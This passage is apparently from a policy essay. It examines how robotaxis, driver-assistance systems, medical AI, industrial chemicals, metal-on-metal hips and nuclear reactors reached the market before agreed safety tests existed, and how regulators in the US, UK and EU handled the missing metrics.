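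A company that removes the steering wheel has more trouble with federal rules. Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals and declared in 2022 that it met the federal standards. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, investigated that declaration. It closed the investigation in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations on public roads, and Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas the next month. Charging for rides required a different exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

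Zoox's delay came from old standards that did not fit its new design, a problem largely separate from how well its software drove. General Motors had a similar experience. In January 2018 it asked for permission to use cars without steering wheels. It withdrew the request in 2020, before receiving a decision, and tried again in 2022 with a different vehicle, which it later cancelled. An agreed test of driving ability would not by itself have removed a rule about mirrors or brake pedals, but it might have made officials more comfortable granting an exception.

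States decide whether driverless cars may operate. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork of rules in which the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. That division is unclear when the vehicle is the driver. Arizona has relied largely on the company's own statement that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails. California requires separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and public use, and another agency licenses companies to carry passengers.

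California never set a maximum crash rate. To get a permit for public use, a company had to describe its tests and certify that it was satisfied the cars were safe. California could control deployment without an agreed metric because it accepted the company's judgement and kept the power to take the permit away.

The extra permits may have delayed Waymo in California. Its service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. San Francisco is also a harder place to drive, so the two-year gap can't be attributed to the rules alone. The service still grew large in California, which accounts for 55% of all the driverless miles in Waymo's data. Hubbard counted 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026.

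### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, operated in San Francisco under the same rules. In August 2023 the state allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars blocked fire engines.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

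Cruise had not failed an agreed test. Weeks before the crash, it had published an analysis of its first million driverless miles showing 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. This favourable average did not protect it, as Koopman and Widen would expect. The state's confidence depended on honest reporting, and without it regulators had little other evidence. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage was unavailable.

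An agreed metric might have allowed Cruise to show that the crash was exceptional, or it might have shown that the company's cars were never good enough. Waymo also lacked an agreed metric, but it kept its permits and expanded under the same rules. Cruise's suspension is therefore better evidence about trust than about missing tests, though a company without a trusted test depends more on being believed.

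### Driver assistance, sold without the proof

Millions of people already own cars with Level 2 automation, which steer, brake and accelerate on their own as long as the driver keeps watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) says these systems reached ordinary passenger cars in the mid-2010s. It finds no standardised way to evaluate either them or driverless Level 4 cars.

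Level 2 systems spread anyway because the law treats the human supervising them as the driver, so American carmakers do not have to show that the systems drive safely by themselves. But IIHS notes that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. One analysis that Koopman and Widen cite estimated that early users of an automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The same cars still looked safer than the American average, an example of the risk subsidy.

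Tesla, the best-known case, released its Autopilot system in October 2015 and sold cars with it for eight years before the main correction. In December 2023, after a long investigation by NHTSA, it recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers' attention. The recall was a software update, so the cars stayed on the road. NHTSA later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

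European countries require approval for these systems as well, and their steering rules limited features such as automatic lane changes. Tesla offered its more advanced system to all North American buyers in November 2022, but European owners were still waiting for it at the end of 2025. This is the clearest evidence in the comparison that proof requirements delay release, because the company and product are the same in both markets, and fleet size and local mapping matter less than they do for taxis. Even so, Tesla would have had to meet specific European limits as well as deal with any gap in the available tests.

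Level 3 cars, an intermediate type of system, are evidence for the opposite conclusion. They drive themselves in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and let the driver look away until the car signals the driver to take over. The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries adopted a regulation for one such system in 2020. The regulation specified numerically which sudden lane changes by other cars a skilled driver could avoid. Mercedes won German approval under it in December 2021 and began sales there in 2022, more than a year before its first American customers could use the system. With an agreed test available, the stricter regime approved the product first. However, the test did not create a large market, and IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare.

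### Britain writes a standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal that fully self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It requires ministers to produce a statement of safety principles and to take it into account when authorising a vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for consultation in June. The government expects secondary legislation to bring the full system into force by the second half of 2027.

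The draft has ten principles. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take particular care around the people most at risk. It should also reduce risk without disproportionately increasing it for any group of road users, which answers one of Koopman and Widen's objections.

Officials considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it for reasons that match Kalra and Paddock's objections. British trials would be too small to give statistically significant results for some years. Police collision data are unreliable in some areas, and crash rates vary by type of road. Above all, ministers need to decide before a vehicle goes into service, but collision figures only become available afterwards.

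Britain is going ahead without a numerical measure of safety. Its vehicle and driving-test agencies have adapted the method examiners use to assess learner drivers, and they intend to apply it first to commercial pilot schemes. It is hard to tell whether examiners will judge "careful and competent" consistently from one company to the next. Participants in the government's public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

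In the consultation, the Department for Transport explains that it rejected a stricter standard, "better than careful and competent", because nobody had defined or measured it and it would go beyond the draft international rules. The department expected the stricter standard to slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits. This reasoning supports the view that a missing metric delays products in an approval regime, but it also shows how a government can avoid the delay by choosing a standard that it thinks it can apply. According to the department, some of the 80 people and organisations who answered an earlier call for evidence thought this approach relied too much on manufacturers' own safety cases and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

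British officials also rely on American evidence. They cite Waymo's injury figures and insurance claims as signs that automated vehicles can outperform average drivers, but warn that the results may not apply in Britain. A country that waits to allow driverless cars can learn from driving that only the looser American rules allowed, much as European patients benefited from heart stent trials that only the American rules required.

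Germany created a legal route earlier, with a 2021 law that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a federal authority has approved the vehicle and a human can monitor it remotely and switch it off. In 2022 the European Union added a type approval for fully automated vehicles, which uses scenario tests and an audit of how the company manages safety. The EU limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A new United Nations regulation, which would require a safety case and use the same "competent and careful" standard as Britain, could take effect in early 2027. It might save companies from proving the same thing separately in each country.

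### How much of the gap a missing metric explains

If Waymo opens in London in 2027, that will be about seven years after it opened in Phoenix. Most of the gap probably has nothing to do with safety metrics.

Florida has allowed cars without a human driver since 2019, with almost no legal requirements and no need for anyone to prove that the cars were safe. Yet Waymo did not open to the public in Tampa until seven years later, in September 2026, when it also opened in Denver and San Diego (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Arizona's history is similar. Google had begun the project in 2009, and Arizona had welcomed testing since 2015, five years before the service opened in Phoenix.

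Immature technology explains much of the early delay, but cost explains more of the later delay, because a taxi company must buy cars, map streets, build depots and hire staff before it earns much in a city. Stumpf described Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 just after the company had raised $5 billion in debt to pay for expansion. With that debt, and with nearly half of its miles earning nothing, Waymo has good reason to start with large, warm American cities, whatever the rules in London or Berlin.

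Liability could also deter companies, but it is a weaker explanation of where they have launched. Under a 2018 British law, insurers pay victims of self-driving crashes first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. American companies face ordinary lawsuits and large jury awards in the United States, but they launched there.

Local politics can block a launch even when the evidence is good. Buckley and colleagues report that several companies were testing in Washington, D.C., and intended to start services as soon as the law allowed. They had the same cars and the same safety record as in Phoenix. Politicians may cite missing proof when they are also worried about taxi drivers' jobs or blocked streets, and an agreed test would resolve only the question of proof. In China, where local authorities also issue permits, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October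 2025. Official support seems to matter more there than whether the rules require permission in advance.

British law could have delayed a public robotaxi service in London by perhaps one or two years at most. Waymo served only a handful of American cities at the end of 2024, so London would probably not have had a service before 2025 or 2026 under any rules. The department spent one of those years, from June 2025 to June 2026, turning "careful and competent" into draft principles. But it had not finished the rules for authorisation, operator licensing or monitoring either, so a ready-made safety metric might have saved several months or no time at all.

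Missing safety metrics may affect fleet size more than the first launch. A company could launch in Munich with a hundred cars and stay well within the EU's limit of 1,500 a year. It could not add 16,000 cars in 14 months, as Waymo plans to do, unless European regulators lifted the cap, which would be easier to justify with a test they trusted.

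## Medical AI inside and outside the approval system

Rules for automated vehicles differ mainly between places, while rules for medical software can differ within one country, depending on what the maker claims the software is for. An American company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that tells a clinic whether a photograph of a patient's eye shows diabetic disease. It doesn't need permission to offer the patient a general chatbot that will discuss the same photograph, as long as it doesn't market the chatbot for diagnosis. If a missing metric holds back only products that need approval, we would expect developers who lack one to either wait for it or find a use that needs no approval.

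### The first AI to diagnose alone

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR, an AI system from a company founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, analyses photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff to determine whether a patient should see a specialist. No doctor has to read the images. The FDA had never authorised a diagnostic AI that worked without a doctor, so the company and the agency had to agree on how to judge one.

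Two of the measures were standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. According to Medicine Iowa, a third measure, "imageability", came out of years of discussion with the FDA. It is the share of patients whose pictures are good enough for the system to give an answer. Without this measure, a system could score well by declining every difficult case.

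*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) set its targets in advance, with advice from the FDA. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. A contractor locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to both the software and the results. Specialists in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the AI's results. Complete results were available for 819 people.

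| Measure | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The system caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, and it gave an answer for 96.1% of the patients whom the specialists had graded. The statistical test was easier than the targets suggest, because the trial only had to show that the true sensitivity was above 75%, allowing for chance. It showed that, but not that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The specialists had not fully graded another 40 patients, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

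The pass mark was still demanding compared with ordinary practice. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly averaged 33%, 34% and 73% sensitivity against the same grading scale. An almost identical version of the AI had reached 97% on a laboratory image set, so a trial in real clinics was a useful check. IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff owned shares in the company, so it is important that the software was locked and the grading was independent.

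IDx's application is dated 12 January 2018, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, and the agency granted it three months later, which is quick for a new type of device. But Abràmoff told FDAnews' *Profile* that the company had spent eight years in discussions with the agency before the trial could begin. A study like Stern's would count only the three-month review. European clinics had been able to use IDx-DR since 2013.

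The missing metric can't account for all of those eight years. The developers were also improving the product. By 2016 they had added deep learning, which made it much more accurate, so an earlier trial might have failed. Europe's rules were also lighter at the time, regardless of whether there was an agreed measure. Still, once the target was settled, the trial and review together took little more than a year.

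When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new type of device, "retinal diagnostic software", and later companies had an easier route to clearance because they could cite IDx-DR as a predicate. Eyenuk's EyeArt won 510(k) clearance in 2020, and a system from AEYE Health followed in 2022. EyeArt still needed a clinical trial, which Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* describes. Eyenuk ran most of that trial before the FDA authorised IDx-DR, so the decision made clearance easier but came too late to guide the trial's design. Companies that designed their trials later could also see from IDx-DR what to measure and roughly what score had been enough.

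### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 96%, came through the 510(k) route. The lack of a general method for judging medical AI has not kept these products off the market, because their makers mostly needed only to compare them with an older product.

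Such a comparison can leave out whether patients do any better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for evidence on the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions for only 3.

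The search would miss unregistered trials, and a program that only makes a scan clearer may not need a trial that measures deaths. Still, the figures suggest that resemblance, like a weak surrogate endpoint for a drug, is quick to check but may be a poor predictor of patient outcomes.

### Permission for changes in advance

Strictly speaking, each software update to an automated car undermines the evidence from the miles driven before it. American medical device law partly addresses this problem. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its product, listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

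The FDA did this as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans and the agency issued guidance on them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has a plan of this kind. A doctor sets the treatment plan, and the app calculates each dose from it. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the changes the company may make, including adding languages, supporting new insulin products, connecting other glucose monitors and updating the largest dose a doctor can set. Every change must pass all of the automated tests. Readings imported from another device must match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always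 produce the same dose. FDA (2025) told the company in its clearance letter that it needs a new clearance if it departs from the change plan in a way that could significantly affect safety.

These pass marks were easy to write because each test has one right answer. A similar plan for a chatbot would have to specify when two differently worded answers are equally safe, and there is no agreed way to do that.

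### Generative AI without a pass mark

Generative AI can give many different answers to the same question, and patients can ask it almost anything, so a company can't test every case. The FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed the problem in November 2024 and November 2025. According to a summary by the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the FDA warned in a paper for the first meeting that its current quantitative methods might not be enough to ensure safe use and that qualitative methods might help. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the agency asked the public in September 2025 for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform after they go on sale.

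In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper instead of the draft guidance many in the industry had expected. One proposal is to assess generative AI somewhat as doctors are assessed, through examinations, supervision and public reporting. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) calls this a competency-based approach. Another proposal is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers of the underlying models could also give the FDA confidential information about those models, which device makers could cite in their applications.

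The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Covington's lawyers point out that it doesn't specify how much evidence a product in each category would need, so the FDA has several candidate methods but no set standard for passing. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, describes it as neither draft guidance nor a change in policy. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since key guidance came years after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that by October 2026 the FDA had made guidance on AI one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

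Whether the FDA has authorised a device based on a large language model depends on what "based on" means. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which contains a language model. UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 that it was the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. But after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

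Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose. The FDA compared the app with an older insulin calculator. Its decision summary mentions voice and text input but not a language model, and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc got clearance in 85 days, mainly by keeping the language model, which nobody knows how to test, out of dosing, where an error could cause an overdose.

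The FDA's official list of AI-enabled devices doesn't yet tag those that contain language models or other foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The agency has promised to look for ways to do so (AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*).

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Others are going ahead. The agency has given a handful of generative tools, including software that drafts reports on chest X-rays, "breakthrough" status, which brings closer help from its staff. The head of Aidoc, which is developing one of these tools, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. An FDA pilot scheme also lets some companies collect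 data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

The lack of a pass mark has therefore probably delayed some generative devices, but nobody knows how many would have passed. Language models still invent facts, and a good test might have kept some of these products off the market for longer.

### What counts as a medical device

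Companies can also avoid the FDA by staying outside the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that person check the reasons independently instead of relying on the output.

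In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and wellness products, leaving more of both outside its review. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk from facts such as blood pressure and a blood test. An expert quoted in the article believed the agency would previously have regulated such predictions, and warned that a doctor might not catch a wrong recommendation. The revision sped up the release of products by requiring less proof, without adding any new way to test them.

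Whether diabetes software needs FDA clearance depends largely on what its maker claims it does. UpDoc needed clearance because it gives patients insulin instructions. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to provide personalised wellness advice, and said the feature did not need an FDA application.

### Tools that hospitals and patients used first

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about its accuracy and had not taken it through FDA review. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

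At the alert level the Michigan hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. The researchers calculated that it would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83% in its own documents. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and in 2022 it released a new version that hospitals could train on their own patients' data.

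Despite their poor accuracy, the alerts sped up treatment in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The effect of a warning depends partly on what staff do with it, which an accuracy score does not measure.

The sepsis model spread without a test, but it is a poor example of a missing metric because suitable metrics already existed. Researchers have used sensitivity and specificity for decades, and the Michigan team needed only a hospital's records to calculate them. No one required that calculation before hospitals switched the model on. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a medical device. In April 2024, when Epic's model had already been in use for years, the agency authorised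 a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

AI scribes, which companies sell as administrative software, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used them in about 2.5 million consultations over 63 weeks from October 2023. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles later randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two tools or to their usual practice. One tool cut the time spent on notes by nearly 10% compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional errors that mattered clinically. The main result was time saved, which is what hospitals are buying, so they can judge a scribe worthwhile without a set limit on dangerous omissions.

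Chatbots have spread more widely than other medical AI. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. At a 2025 meeting of the FDA's advisers, one researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used the models for mental health. OpenAI says its health features are meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. That description helps keep them outside medical device law, though people can still ask for a diagnosis.

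A model's good scores on medical questions may not predict how well people do when they use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Users often left out important details or did not pick out the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, but examination questions cannot measure the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

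OpenAI's own test, HealthBench, uses doctors' criteria to score answers in 5,000 conversations. But no regulator has set a minimum score for ChatGPT, and a low score would not legally prevent a release.

### Software under the European device rules

A regulation adopted in 2017 tightened the European Union's rules for medical devices. It moved most medical software into a higher risk class, so makers now need a certificate from an authorised assessor, called a notified body. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (Svempe, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on the obstacles the regulation created, though many of the papers covered devices in general. Its table of obstacles cites 18 papers on higher costs, 13 on the shortage of notified bodies and 8 on missing guidance.

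Those counts reflect what researchers wrote about and do not measure the time lost to each problem. But a survey of device firms gives a similar ranking, with 70% naming cost as their greatest challenge and 59% naming lack of clarity as one of the greatest.

A shortage of assessors can delay a product even when everyone agrees on the test. Only 46 notified bodies could assess devices under the regulation in May 2024, and between 15% and 30% of small and medium-sized firms had no access to one in 2022, according to an industry association. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a median time of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. From February 2027, European law will limit how long each stage can take. This addresses the queue more directly than the lack of guidance.

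Missing guidance is a problem more specific to AI. Svempe found few detailed requirements for AI products, and European guidance treats a change to an algorithm as significant, so the notified body has to review it. Under a change plan approved in the United States, a company could make some of the same updates without seeking approval again. Clearer European guidance would help, but the company would still have to pay for the assessment and wait its turn.

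IDx-DR reached European clinics five years before American ones, but the United States now has the advantage. In a survey that Svempe cites, 89% of companies were considering putting the United States ahead of the EU. Europe's heavier requirements probably contributed more to this change than missing metrics did, because both places lacked an agreed test for much of this software.

Unclear rules may also affect which companies take part. *Stuck in translation* (Landers, Vayena and colleagues, 2023) collected the views of 46 people working in Swiss digital health, including regulators, insurers and founders. Participants thought uncertainty put off drug companies, which are used to strict approval, and left more of the field to start-ups. The head of one start-up did not know which device class to choose and had heard that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes. Most participants joined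 through personal referrals, so their informed opinions can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. Svempe also warns that small companies may market their products as wellness tools to escape the rules.

### Delay and diversion

The missing metric probably delayed some medical AI products and diverted others to uses that needed less proof. IDx-DR could not avoid review because its purpose was to diagnose, and working out how to judge it took up part of its eight-year wait. Generative devices now face a similar wait. But many of the companies that Levy Friedman describes had a choice, and they kept to uses that needed less proof. An agreed test might lead some of them to seek clearance, but others would still avoid it because it is expensive and they can sell wellness advice without it.

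Diversion away from FDA approval does not explain why the most widely used products spread. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general product, and patients brought their own medical questions to it. Hospitals bought AI scribes because doctors spend hours on notes. These products would probably have spread even if the FDA had settled on a test for generative AI in 2024, because their makers would not have had to take it.

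## Technologies that spread before their safety tests existed

Health chatbots and driver-assistance systems reached millions of people before anyone had agreed how to test their safety. It is too early to know how a test introduced after they spread would affect either. Industrial chemicals, metal-on-metal hip implants and nuclear reactors are more informative because each spread without an agreed measure of safety and later got at least a partial one.

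In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, that gives reason to expect late safety tests to achieve little. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology's harms are hard to foresee at first, because the technology is still changing and many effects appear only with large-scale use. By then businesses and habits depend on the technology, so it is hard to change.

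### Chemicals and the evidence needed to get evidence

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but it could go on selling an existing one without testing it. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

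The EPA could order companies to test an existing chemical only after finding either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and exposure was substantial. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) points out that a finding of possible risk often required the information the EPA was trying to collect. Casper and his colleagues fear the same circular problem in AI policy. For a finding based on exposure, the agency had to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long. Each testing rule took 2 to 10 years, and by 2005 the EPA had ordered tests on only 185 chemicals.

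In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It checked for six kinds of information needed for a first assessment of a chemical's hazards. Only 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43% had none.

New chemicals did not need test data either. The EPA usually predicted their toxicity from chemicals with similar structures, but it could restrict a new chemical until it had enough data. By 2005, companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals they had submitted. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up on a chemical when the agency asked for tests and they weren't sure sales would cover the cost of testing. Under the same law, missing data kept existing chemicals on the market but kept some new ones off it.

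### The asbestos ruling and the 2016 reform

Asbestos was the EPA's test case for banning an existing chemical, and the ban failed despite strong evidence of harm. By the 1960s, scientists widely agreed that asbestos caused cancer. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

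The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The agency had compared a ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules might save. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million. For asbestos pipe alone, it estimated that the ban would save about three lives at a cost of $128–227 million, or at least $43 million per life.

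These figures left out many of the benefits because the EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000, and asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The court refused to let the agency justify high costs with benefits it had not tried to calculate. It also criticised the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitute materials, some of which were known to cause cancer.

Part of the problem was that the law did not define an "unreasonable" risk, so the EPA had no fixed standard to meet. Rothschild (2023) argues in *Unreasonable Risk* that the agency could have justified the ban with information it already had, although many people concluded that the law's cost-benefit test made bans impossible. The argument is based on archival documents from the EPA. In Rothschild's account, the agency refused to put numbers on all the benefits and spent years in a dispute with the White House budget office.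 That explanation fits the court's specific complaints. But even with a better estimate of the benefits, the EPA would still have had to show that every milder measure was inadequate.

The EPA never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the original law. Even so, American asbestos consumption fell by more than 90% between 1973 and 1989. Lawsuits, workplace limits and bad publicity probably all contributed. In 1973 the same court had upheld damages for an insulation worker, and *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts how that case opened the modern era of asbestos lawsuits.

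Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA no longer considers cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must have at least 20 existing chemicals under evaluation at any time. Between the reform and early 2026, it completed rules for ten existing chemicals, compared with five chemicals or groups of chemicals between 1976 and 2005.

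The reform made the rules for new chemicals more like an approval regime. The EPA must decide on each one's safety, and a lack of information is enough reason to restrict it. From 2017 to 2022, the agency typically met its deadline for these reviews less than 10% of the time. GAO linked the delays to difficulty recruiting staff. In JD Supra's *The Coalition for Chemical Innovations Offers Four Principles to Guide Congress’s Efforts*, an industry group complains that the delays keep older and often riskier chemicals in use. The group has an interest in faster reviews, but its complaint is plausible wherever a new chemical would replace a more dangerous one.

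People still disagree about how to show that a risk is unreasonable. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges sharply criticised the agency's risk assessment. Two months later, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the same court left a 2024 ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos in place because none of the challengers had shown that they had the right to sue. The court did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough.

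### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball that moves inside a cup. Many cups have a plastic lining that wears down, so manufacturers hoped a metal ball in a metal cup would last longer in active patients. In the mid-2000s, about a third of American hip replacements were metal-on-metal. The best-known design, the ASR, came from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company.

DePuy sold the ASR hip implant in the United States through the 510(k) route, without a new clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of similarity claims behind it through 95 earlier devices. Many devices in such chains had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results. A manufacturer could also claim similarity to parts of different devices, even if nobody had tested those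 parts together.

A long chain of comparisons can hide a large change. Suppose each new hip implant fails 10% more often than the one before it, a difference too small to notice without a big trial. After ten steps, the failure rate would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), though each comparison would have looked reasonable.

Surgeons had an agreed measure of success, the revision rate, which is the share of implants that need another operation within a given time. In 2000 the body that advises Britain's health service set a benchmark of no more than 10% in ten years. Like deaths per mile for automated cars, the revision rate was widely accepted but took too long to measure before release. Laboratory machines could measure wear much sooner, but they usually held the implant's cup at a good angle, which surgeons cannot always achieve in a patient.

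National registries, which record each implant and any later operation on it, provided the missing evidence. Australia's registry identified unusually high rates of repeat surgery for DePuy's ASR hip implant in 2007, and DePuy stopped selling it there in December 2009. The registry for England and Wales then found that about 12% of patients with one version and 13% with the other had needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 people.

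The United States had no comparable registry. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that the 510(k) process had kept the FDA from noticing the high revision rates, according to The Gray Sheet's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*. Full premarket approval might not have caught the problem either. Rita Redberg, the paper's senior researcher, told UCSF (2013) that even that stricter process doesn't always involve randomised trials. A two-year trial could also have ended before many of the failures appeared.

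Surgeons largely stopped using metal-on-metal hips after the recall, including designs that failed much less often than the ASR. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, and no manufacturer has obtained it. Sales had mostly collapsed before this requirement, but it has probably discouraged companies from trying to sell these hips again.

### Reactors without a number

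American utilities had ordered more than 150 nuclear reactors by the end of 1973, before anyone had published a full estimate of how likely a serious accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission relied instead on cautious design and several layers of protection, such as emergency cooling and a strong containment building.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had tried to quantify the risk of a reactor accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 government study which estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. A poll of experts put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure. An update in the mid-1960s produced two estimates. One was a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, and the other was so low that a reactor running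 since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

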